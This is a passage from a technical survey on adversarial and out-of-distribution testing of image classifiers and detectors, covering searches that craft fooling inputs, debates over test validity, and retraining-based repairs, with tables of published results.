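Autoencoder-based detectors should resist feature matching. An autoencoder compresses an image into features and reconstructs the image from them, and the detector's score is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. If an X-ray had the features of a face, the autoencoder would reconstruct a face, and the large difference would reveal that the X-ray is out-of-distribution. This protects only against feature matching, however. Yoon and colleagues searched for images with a low score on a refined autoencoder detector and reduced its AUROC from 0.935 to 0.005. Liang and colleagues failed against one detector, a certified one that also models the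 pixels themselves.

### Searching a generator's faces

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, dropped the limit on how much an image may change. They used StyleGAN, a generative model, trained on either photographs of faces or cartoon faces. StyleGAN makes each image from a list of numbers, and they searched for a list that produces a face the classifier labels as, say, an airplane. With white-box access, the search follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator. With black-box access, it uses Powell's method, which improves the list along one direction at a time.

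The search made undefended CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign classifiers output the chosen label in 97–100% of white-box attempts and 62–97% of black-box attempts, depending on the classifier and the type of face.

Hu and Pang then attacked classifiers defended by Outlier Exposure and by ATOM, which trains on perturbed versions of the outliers selected as most informative. Both defences accepted fewer than 0.3% of ordinary outliers. A crafted face counted as a success only if it passed the detector and received the chosen label.

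| Defence | White-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, CIFAR-10 | White-box, traffic signs | Black-box, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 13–56% | 35–75% | 23–73% | 1–7% |
| ATOM | 56–86% | 11–34% | 55–63% | 0.2–3% |

These estimates are rough because Hu and Pang made only ten attempts per class, and they are lower than a better search would achieve. In one test against Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, the white-box search succeeded 13% of the time and the black-box search 63%. A white-box searcher can do everything a black-box searcher can, so the white-box search, which uses gradients, must have been getting stuck. In a separate comparison, replacing its optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each step, raised its success rate from 27% to 49% against Outlier Exposure and from 86% to 99% against ATOM.

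### Searching natural variations

Cameras are unlikely to produce a carefully chosen pattern of tiny pixel changes. To test detectors on more likely changes, Yoon and colleagues restricted the search to three kinds of variation on an out-of-distribution image.

The geometric search uses five numbers to rotate the image by up to 45 degrees, shift it by up to 10 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide, rescale it and slant it. The colour search uses four, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third search makes new images from lists of 64 numbers, using a version of StyleGAN trained on the foreign data set.

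Let z be the list of numbers, g(z) the resulting image and f the detector's score, where a higher score means more foreign. The aim is to find the z with the lowest f(g(z)), which gives the outlier that the detector trusts most. A search that only ever moves downhill tends to get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours. Yoon and colleagues therefore draw samples from a probability distribution that favours low scores:

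p_f(z) = (1/Z) · exp(−f(g(z)) / T)

Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and T is a temperature. They rescaled the scores so that those of normal images had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set T to 1. An image with a score of 1 is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as one with a score of 4. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most trusted outlier.

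Nobody can compute Z in practice, because that would take the score of every possible image. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the problem by using only ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels:

1. Start from a random z.
2. Propose a nearby z by adding a little Gaussian noise.
3. If the new image has a lower score, move there.
4. If its score is higher by some amount Δ, move there anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T). For Δ = 0.5 this is 61%, and for Δ = 3 it is 5%.
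5. After 2,000 steps, keep the image with the lowest score seen along the way.

The occasional uphill moves let the search leave a poor solution. With unlimited steps it would eventually find the lowest score, but 2,000 steps don't guarantee this. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 of these searches, or ten million images, for each detector and type of variation. The method needs only black-box access.

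They first tested the search on three detectors, including one based on Glow, that had a known weakness for blurry and nearly uniform images. As expected, the search found images of both kinds.

### How the near-perfect detectors separated

The main experiment tested detectors published between 2018 and 2021, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN's house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. Six detectors had an AUROC above 0.99 on unaltered house numbers. The table shows how these six performed on crafted inputs. For comparison, it includes results from a black-box search for small perturbations of about 2.5 brightness levels.

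| Detector | Unaltered | Small perturbation | Geometry | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

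The gap between the best and worst of the six detectors is 0.005 on unaltered images and 0.724 on generated ones. The Mahalanobis detector, which did worst on the generated images, measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. CSI, which did best, learns its features by comparing transformed copies of images. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it copes so well with changes in geometry and colour because its training probably included similar changes.

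Detectors that resisted one search often didn't resist another. Small perturbations barely affected ATOM, which was trained against them, but its AUROC fell to 0.616 on generated images. SNGP failed under small perturbations, but colour changes degraded it only modestly.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the out-of-distribution dataset. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, CSI's AUROC on generated images was only 0.484, and ATOM had the highest at 0.771.

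Outliers found by attacking one detector often fooled others of similar design. Outlier Exposure and CSI work quite differently, and each detected the worst-case outliers found for the other. Using both might therefore help, although an attacker could search for images that fool both at once, as Nguyen and colleagues did with three classifiers.

### A discovery or a harsher test

Some of the fall in AUROC comes from searching for the worst case. If a detector wrongly accepted one variation in a thousand, a search that tried 2,000 independent variations of each image would find an accepted one for about 86% of the images. This is only a rough guide because the steps of a real search are not independent. Still, even a very good detector will do much worse on the worst of 2,000 attempts than on a typical image, so CSI's 0.893 doesn't mean that it performs poorly on ordinary house numbers.

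AUROC also hid failures on the collected images, because it averages over millions of pairs and a single bad case barely changes it. Yoon and colleagues took the outlier that each detector scored as most normal and ranked it among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.993, yet it scored one unaltered photo of a house number as more normal than 9,931 of the test images.

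Going by these ranks, CSI would have to reject about 18% of normal images just to reject every unaltered house number, and Outlier Exposure about 44%. To reject the worst generated images as well, CSI would have to reject about 31% of normal images and Outlier Exposure 82%.

The Mahalanobis detector also had an unfair advantage on SVHN, because 1,000 SVHN images were used to set some of its weights. On unaltered CelebA faces, which were not used this way, its AUROC was only 0.796, compared with 0.998 for ATOM. Testing on a second out-of-distribution dataset would have revealed the problem without any crafted inputs.

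A lower score isn't a discovery in itself, and the images that the searches returned are better evidence. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pictures tinted pink or cyan, which counts as a type of failure because a tester can tint more pictures and try them. The AUROC figures are consistent with this, since changes of colour alone lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.484 on house numbers and 0.064 on faces.

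Yoon and colleagues also noticed that ACET tended to accept generated faces with a certain expression and that SSD, another detector, accepted photographs of blonde white women. They found these patterns by inspecting sample images, so these are possible faults to investigate rather than established ones.

I would call the colour bias a modest discovery.

The idea that colour might matter came from Yoon and colleagues, who chose to vary it; the search only identified which colours the detector accepted. They acknowledge that a detector could pass all their searches and still accept other outliers, because people choose the foreign data sets.

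### Whether the altered inputs are still foreign

A detector that accepts an altered image is wrong only if the image is still out-of-distribution. It may not be, because the search changes the image to make the detector score it as normal. If the detector is good, the result may actually be a normal image.

When Liang and colleagues crafted inputs from random noise against JEM, a classifier that also learns which images are likely, many of the results looked like CIFAR-10 pictures. The limit on changes was loose enough to allow this, at about 46 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly across a 32-by-32 image. JEM was arguably right to accept those pictures, which suggest that it had learned something about what the classes look like. Starting from a colour spiral produced twisted shapes that belonged to no class, and JEM's AUROC on these was 0.513 using confidence and 0.559 using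 density.

The other attacks are less prone to this problem. A photograph of a building still shows a building after changing by eight brightness levels, and a rotated house number is still a house number. CIFAR-10's ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so these images are OOD under the definition by kinds. A generator trained only on faces is also unlikely to produce an image of a truck.

Generators have a different weakness. Yoon and colleagues' generator made realistic images from random lists of numbers, but the search sometimes found lists for which it produced noise. They kept these images in the results because noise is also OOD for CIFAR-10, so some of the fall in the "Generated" column may come from noise rather than from plausible house numbers.

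### Detectors built on vision-language models

Many newer detectors use CLIP or a similar model that connects images and text. The developer writes a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a chair", and often some captions for everything else, such as "an unrelated object". The detector compares the image's embedding with each caption's embedding and accepts the image if a class caption matches much better than the rest. It needs no training on images of the known classes.

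These detectors do very well on the usual benchmarks, much as the older ones did on SVHN. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, tested nine of them on harder datasets. One separates closely related ImageNet classes, for example treating Dalmatians as in-distribution and Great Pyrenees dogs as out-of-distribution. Others use photographs from wildlife cameras and satellite images of buildings and land. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors.

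| Detector | Usual benchmark | Related ImageNet classes | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
| CLIPN-A | 0.938 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.576 | 0.563 |

NegLabel was the best of the nine detectors on the usual benchmark and on wildlife cameras, but NegPrompt did best on related classes. None did much better than guessing on satellite images. CLIP also classified those images poorly, so it may not represent the categories well enough to identify images outside them.

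Noda and colleagues exposed large differences between apparently similar detectors, as Yoon and colleagues had, but by choosing harder photographs instead of crafting inputs. This complicates the case for crafting inputs to discover vulnerabilities, because collected images can also reveal failures that an easy benchmark misses, and they leave no doubt that those failures could occur naturally.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that common image noise and corruption hardly affect these detectors, but the wording of the captions affects them a great deal. Developers normally choose the wording, so this is mainly a warning to them. The resistance to noise is reassuring for images from blurry cameras, but it is little evidence that the detectors would withstand a deliberate search for inputs that fool them. Random dots didn't fool OpenCLIP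 either, but the dots SPOOK chose did.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a detector's score to guide a search. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, repaints part of a picture. The method then uses the gradient of the detector's score to adjust the model's starting noise, and repeats the process. The search targets the border between accepted and rejected images to produce difficult training examples for CLIP, so it doesn't measure how badly a detector can fail.

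The closest evidence on worst cases comes from attacks on CLIP as a classifier. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most four brightness levels, reduced CLIP's accuracy from 65.4% to 0% on flowers and from 52.1% to 0% on cars. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that a larger CLIP model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 0.0%, averaged over ImageNet and four of its variants.

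These attacks start from normal images and make CLIP choose the wrong caption. A detector built on CLIP uses the same embeddings and the same kind of captions, so an attacker who can move a flower's embedding towards the wrong caption can probably move an out-of-distribution image's embedding towards a class caption too. On average, the SPOOK images matched their target captions more closely than real photographs did, so a detector that looked only at the highest similarity to a class caption would accept many of them. Adding captions for unrelated things might help the detector catch some, but a search could take those captions into account too.

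CLIP can also help detect attacks on other networks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it to spot adversarial examples without training on any, and combines several prompts because each is sensitive to different attacks. An attacker who knows about this defence can search for inputs that fool both CLIP and the original classifier, which is a harder test of the detector than an attack on the classifier alone.

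## Whether a failure on a crafted input matters

A search can find inputs that fool almost any image classifier and many of the detectors meant to protect it. The relevance premise is the further claim that these failures matter when networks are used in practice. Software testers have a principled reason to doubt this, because they normally judge a program only on the inputs it is supposed to handle.

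### The objection from validity

A function that computes real square roots can mishandle −4 without being faulty. Its specification covers only zero and positive numbers, so testing it on negative numbers doesn't show how well it computes roots. Similarly, the specification of an animal classifier covers only pictures of animals. No animal name is correct for a picture of static, so "cheetah" is no more wrong than "robin", and a confident label on such a picture isn't a bug. The time a developer spends on these pictures could go to photographs of real animals that the network mislabels.

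Riccio and Tonella (2022) make the objection precise in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They define a valid input as one that a person who knows the task can confidently assign one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier.

Valid inputs don't have to be realistic or in-distribution. A digitally altered image of a dog may look nothing like a photograph, but it is valid as long as people can see that it shows an animal. A sketch of a dog is also valid, though it is OOD for a network trained on photographs. The objection therefore applies to fooling images and to X-rays shown to an ImageNet classifier, but not to the Go positions that defeated KataGo or to adversarial examples that people still recognise.

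### Neuron coverage and invalid tests

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) measured how many invalid inputs testing tools produce. The tools it studied try to raise neuron coverage, a measure that *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

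The measure is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Code coverage is of little use for networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, ten random images ran all the code of every network tested but covered at most 34% of the neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies that use coverage of this general kind. The assumption is that tests which exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors.

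Dola and colleagues ran three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight classifiers of MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. They judged validity with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that they trained on the same images as the classifier. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and the program draws one list from it.
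2. A decoder turns the list into a mean and a spread for every pixel.
3. The program computes how probable the original pixels are under these means and spreads. This reconstruction probability tends to be high for images like the training data.
4. The program rejects the image as invalid if the reconstruction probability is below a threshold.

To set the threshold for MNIST, they computed reconstruction probabilities for ordinary digits and for FashionMNIST's clothing images, then chose the value that best separated the two. They avoided testing on CIFAR-10 because of the density problem Nalisnick and colleagues had found with it.

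On average, the VAE classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic. For DeepXplore, the share it rejected depended on how the tool altered the image. On MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the tests made by adding a patch of random pixels, but fewer than 1% of those made by altering random squares.

Invalid tests can also make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. In one example, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 of a classifier's 52 neurons, or 0.692. The first 100 invalid tests covered 35, including six that the valid tests had missed, which raised the combined coverage to 0.808. Across all the networks, tools and coverage measures, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons, so maximizing coverage does not steer a tool away from invalid inputs.

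This is partly a problem with neuron coverage itself. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) found that two inputs could cover every neuron of a small digit classifier, presumably with a lower threshold than the 0.25 that Dola and colleagues used. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) questions the measure's usefulness because a few inputs are usually enough for high coverage.

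Replacing the threshold with a continuous measure creates other problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises a newer criterion that scores tests by how much neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the tester has checked more cases.

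The 42% figure also depends on the validator. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the new validator rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests. The VAE had rejected 36–46% of the tests for three of the networks and fewer than 1% for the fourth.

### What people recognise

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online to test whether humans could recognise generated images. They tested five generators on MNIST and SVHN, and four of them on ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images per digit data set and, where it supported ImageNet, 20 for that data set. The intended label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two people assessed each image and could answer that it showed nothing from the task.

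Dola and colleagues' method and SelfOracle, two automated validators based on VAEs, classified the same images as valid or invalid. SelfOracle sets its threshold using only the training images. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images, and their classifications matched people's 78% of the time.

An agreement rate of 78% is lower than a program would have achieved by accepting every image. The two assessors agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid, so accepting everything would have matched their judgement 90% of the time. The validators did worst on DeepXplore's digits, of which people accepted 75 and rejected 18. Both validators accepted all 18 of the invalid digits and rejected at least 60 of the valid ones.

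Riccio and Tonella trace many of the wrong rejections to MNIST's perfectly black backgrounds. A little grey noise makes an image unlike anything in the training data, but people ignore the noise. DeepXplore also turned some digits almost completely white or black. If the validators accepted these digits, the validators may have the same weakness as density models, which often assign high likelihood to plain images.

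The validators are OOD detectors and make errors, which weakens the objection that many crafted inputs are invalid. Dola and colleagues counted 42% of tests as invalid because a model classified them as unlike the training data, but people might recognise many of them. A better validator may be possible. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several image measures with active learning, in which the program chooses examples for people to label. This combination significantly outperformed single-measure validators.

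Even if an image is valid, the network may not have made a mistake. A generator usually keeps the original label after changing an image, but the change can turn a 5 into a 1. If the network then outputs "1", the tool reports an error although the output is right. The table gives results for some of the generators, and its last column is the share of valid images that still showed the intended digit or object.

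| Generator | Data | Accepted by SelfOracle | Accepted by people | Intended label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | MNIST | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepXplore | MNIST | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad | SVHN | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus | SVHN | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad | ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |

DLFuzz adds slight noise to existing images, which usually preserves the label but produces little that is new. Sinvad changes the numbers a generative model uses to make an image. Its house numbers (SVHN) looked convincing, but 91% of the valid ones no longer showed the original digit, a 5. Averaged over the five tools, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. Changed labels are a bigger problem than invalid images for anyone counting a network's errors, because a validator that only detects unfamiliar images won't catch them.

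DeepJanus produced black-and-white digits for SVHN, whose real pictures are in colour. SelfOracle rejected 99% of them, but people recognised most as house numbers. The images people recognised are valid as well as out-of-distribution, so a network's mistakes on those that keep their label are ordinary errors even by the software testers' standard.

### Programs that reject and networks that answer

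A careful square-root function reports an error when it receives −4. If it returned 2 without a warning, the rest of the program would use a meaningless number. A classifier given static behaves more like this second version. Dola and colleagues describe a conventional component as first checking whether its input is valid, then either running the main computation or reporting an error. Most networks have no such check, and many of the same neurons respond to valid and invalid inputs.

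A defender of the objection can reply that checking the input is the caller's job. Many functions are documented as accepting only certain inputs, with no guarantee about how they behave on others. On this view, the fault lies in a system that passes pictures to the classifier without checking them, not in the classifier.

Dola and colleagues sketch a design in which an OOD detector examines each input first, and the network runs only if the detector accepts it. Developers would then test the network on in-distribution inputs and the detector on a much wider range.

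This answers the objection for detectors, because rejecting foreign inputs is their specified task. A detector that accepts an altered X-ray as an ordinary photograph has failed at that task. For a classifier without a detector, a fooling image is evidence that the system needs some kind of check. One image is enough to establish this, so more examples add very little unless they reveal a different kind of failure.

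### Attackers and accidents

An attacker doesn't care whether an input is valid, so a security tester has to consider every input an attacker could submit, including ones that make no sense to a person. But a failure on such an input matters for security only if an attacker would gain from it, could get the input into the system, and has no easier way to get the same result.

These conditions hold for only some systems. If a website ranked uploaded pictures with CLIP, spammers would have a reason to make one image that matches many searches, as Freiberger and colleagues did. An attacker would have less reason to fool a wildlife camera, and would also have to print the pattern and get the camera to photograph it. Crafted images can also stop working after mild compression, as most of the SPOOK images did.

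Foreign inputs can also reach a system by accident. A wildlife camera may photograph an animal that isn't on its list, and a person may attach the wrong picture to a question. The evidence that such accidents cause harm is weaker than the evidence that they confuse networks. Dola and colleagues tested classifiers on research data sets, as did Riccio and Tonella, and neither study documents a failure in a deployed system.

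*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) comes closer to everyday mistakes. In its tests, a chat-style model received questions with blank or wrong images, and people sorted the replies. Some replies acknowledged the problem or described the image actually shown. Others were what the researchers call a "mirage". The unmodified model's mirage rate was 39.4% by the human labels, 44.8% by an automated judge that saw the images, and 74.1% by another that saw only the text. Nobody had optimised the images to fool the model, so this kind of failure doesn't require a motivated attacker.

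Crafted inputs are a poor way to estimate how often inputs that arise by accident cause errors, because crafted inputs come from a search for the worst case. To estimate the error rate of a wildlife camera, a tester should collect the out-of-distribution pictures the camera is likely to take, as Noda and colleagues did for some of their tests.

Crafting inputs can still help if the search varies image properties that also vary in ordinary use. Yoon and colleagues found a detector that accepted pictures tinted pink or cyan. A camera with the wrong colour balance could produce a similar tint, so this failure is more relevant than one that requires 500 carefully placed dots.

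### Three purposes for crafted inputs

Whether validity matters depends on the purpose of the test. Security testers look for ways to make a system do harm, functional testers check whether it does its job in normal use, and researchers use crafted inputs to study what a network has learned.

| Purpose | Suitable inputs | Do they have to be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Anything an attacker could submit, including fooling images | No |
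| Functional testing of a classifier | Recognisable images with a known label that could plausibly arise in use | Yes |
| Functional testing of a detector | Foreign images that could plausibly reach it, as well as normal ones | No |
| Study of learned features | Images that isolate the effect of one feature | No |

Riccio and Tonella consider tools that alter individual pixels more relevant to security than to functional testing, because the resulting patterns rarely occur naturally unless a camera malfunctions. A fooling image made of dots can be a serious security problem without being evidence of how accurately a classifier labels photographs.

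Invalid images can reveal what a network has learned, but they don't establish what it relies on in photographs. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) tests reliance more directly with a tool called Detect. The tool generates a face with StyleGAN, changes one of the generator's internal values, and measures the effect on a classifier that detects glasses. A vision-language model then compares the two faces and checks whether the glasses changed. If they didn't, but the classifier's score for glasses fell by at least 40%, the classifier relied on something irrelevant.

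Chen and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both over 99% accurate at detecting glasses. They counted only features that had a large effect on more than one face. The changed feature was irrelevant to glasses in 86 of the 415 influential images for ResNet-50 and 113 of the 168 for the transformer. ResNet-50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to broader features such as the width of the face and the lighting.

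These are useful findings about two classifiers that look almost equally good on a test set. The counts are less precise than they look, because StyleGAN can't always change one feature in isolation. Adjusting the eyebrows may also slightly alter the glasses, and Chen and colleagues ignore small side effects.

### Generating valid but unusual tests

Several recent tools try to avoid the objection by producing images that people can still label. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, do this with a diffusion model. Their tool, HyNeA, works in four steps:

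1. The diffusion model generates an image of a chosen class, such as a pizza, which the classifier labels correctly.
2. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model, leaving the original fixed.
3. It adjusts the copy so that the new image moves towards a chosen wrong label while staying close to the first image.
4. It stops when the classifier changes its answer.

HyNeA produced a misclassification in every attempt against three ImageNet classifiers and needed about 25 or fewer classifier runs per image. Human raters judged that 78.7% of its images still showed the original class, compared with 46.3% for GIFTbench and 28.7% for Mimicry, two earlier generators. But the human study was small. Twenty people rated 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench, and their agreement was only fair. About a fifth of HyNeA's apparent errors are also doubtful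 because raters did not confirm the label.

An image that stays close to a normal one is more likely to be valid but less likely to be unusual. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this trade-off by varying a setting of StyleGAN called truncation. If w is the list of numbers that determines an image and w̄ is the average list, truncation replaces w with

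w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ is between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.6, every list moves 40% of the way towards the average. The images become more typical, so people find them easier to recognise.

On MNIST, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 test images as valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with truncation at ψ = 0.6. The average visual difference between pairs of accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the share of accepted images rose from 52% to 68%, and variety also fell. Truncation therefore makes tests more valid partly by removing the unusual images that a search for OOD failures is meant to find.

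Another option is to decide in advance which unusual inputs matter. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates test images from written requirements. Each requirement has a precondition, which describes the input, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy. For example, a developer could require that a digit classifier label a 7 correctly even when the digit is very thick and leans far to the left. The tool would then generate such images, and any label other than "7" would count as a failure. This works for rare inputs as well as common ones, if the generator can produce them. But developers must write the requirements first, so the method is better suited to checking for failures they can already describe than to discovering unknown ones.

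## Training on crafted inputs as a repair

The repair premise is that knowing about failures permits repairs that extend beyond the inputs found. The usual repair is to train the network on those inputs, with either a reject label or low confidence as the target. If the network then rejects the training images or gives them low confidence, that is weak evidence of a broader repair, because it may have memorised them. It is more informative to repeat the search on the repaired network or to test it on OOD inputs of a different kind, such as unfamiliar photographs or images from another search, but few repairs have been tested in both ways.

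### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the most direct version in 2014:

1. Evolve CPPN images that fool a network with n classes.
2. Put a sample of these images into a new class, number n + 1, for fooling images.
3. Train a new network on the enlarged data set.
4. Run the same search against the new network, add what it finds to the extra class, and repeat.

On MNIST they began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are of each digit, and added 1,000 in each later round until they stopped at the fifteenth network. The retrained networks learned to recognise the earlier fooling images, but the search kept finding new ones. The networks' median confidence in the images it found was 99.99% for the original network, 97.42% for the second and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.52% for the fourth and 76.13% for the seventh, but returned to above 97% one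 round later each time. After nine rounds of defence, KataGo likewise beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to new ones.

The repair worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues gave the extra class 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has photographs, and trained a new AlexNet. The median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling without this over-representation of fooling images, though on MNIST it made no difference.

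Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the new AlexNet had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although its training set contained no pictures like them. The repair therefore generalised to CPPN images that the search had not made. But the researchers tested the retrained network only on CPPN images, and for only one round. Images of static or images made by gradient ascent might still have fooled it.

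Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with much lighter retraining. They added 10,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class but adjusted only the network's last layer. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
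| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The SPOOF row is an unfair comparison because Gupta and colleagues allowed the search 150,000 tries per class against the retrained networks and only 50,000 against the originals. They extended it because confidence was still rising at 50,000. Retraining evidently slowed SPOOF down, but the longer search still took only half an hour for all 1,000 AlexNet classes and under five hours for ViT-B/16.

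The other two searches had the same number of tries before and after retraining. In five of the six cases, retraining changed little or made things slightly worse. The exception was direct encoding against ResNet-50, but even after retraining, the mean confidence was 16.06% and the search succeeded for 35.4% of the classes.

The two studies are most comparable in their tests of AlexNet on CPPN images. Confidence fell by 76 percentage points in 2014 and by 7 in 2025, although both groups gave the extra class seven or eight times as many images as an ordinary class. The frozen layers are the most likely reason for the difference. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, so if those layers are frozen, adding a class only adds another weighted sum of the same features. If a fooling image and a photograph of a fence have nearly the same features,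 no choice of weights can give them very different scores. Training the whole network can change the features.

On this account, ResNet-50's existing features must already separate dense static from photographs fairly well, so a new last layer was enough. That would also explain why retraining did nothing against CPPN images on the same network. Nobody has run the decisive experiment of retraining all the layers of a modern network and then attacking it with SPOOF at equal budgets.

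### Lowering confidence on noise

A network can also learn to be unsure about OOD inputs without getting an extra class. Hein and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) and ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). Let p_k(x) be the probability that the network gives to class k for an image x. CEDA minimises

mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean of max_k log p_k(z),

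where x is a training image with the correct label y, and z is a noise image. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes it is 0 at full confidence and −2.30 when all the probabilities are 0.1, so minimising it pushes the network towards an even split.

The weakness of CEDA is that random noise images are only isolated points, and there may be other images close to them on which the network is still confident. ACET therefore searches around each noise image for the worst case:

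mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean of max_{‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε} max_k log p_k(u).

Here u ranges over the perturbation ball of size ε around z. Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255. That is nearly ten times the usual limit of eight levels, but a noise image is still noise after changes this large. Each training step uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent to search for the u with the highest confidence.

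They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and the rest by drawing random pixel values. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast. With λ = 1, half of every training batch was noise. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Searched noise" is noise that a 200-step search has altered to raise the network's confidence. The AUROC uses confidence as the detector's score.

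| Images shown | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Searched noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
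| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

CEDA repaired the network only against the kind of noise used in training. A search starting from that noise still raised the network's confidence to 0.985. ACET stopped this search too, even though the test used five times as many steps as training. ACET therefore did what the fooling class had failed to do on MNIST, at least for images within the perturbation ball.

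The results for other kinds of input are mixed. On house numbers, CEDA's training on plain noise raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.978, and ACET's search added only 0.003. Neither method helped with photographs of classrooms or with the photographs in CIFAR-100, which resemble CIFAR-10's pictures far more than noise does. Hein and colleagues saw similarly mixed results with an MNIST network. ACET lowered its confidence on clothing pictures from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752.

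The search contributed more when the network was trained on house numbers. The AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.938 with ordinary training, 0.960 with CEDA and 0.973 with ACET. Training on crafted noise can therefore improve detection of natural images, but the size of the improvement depends on the training data.

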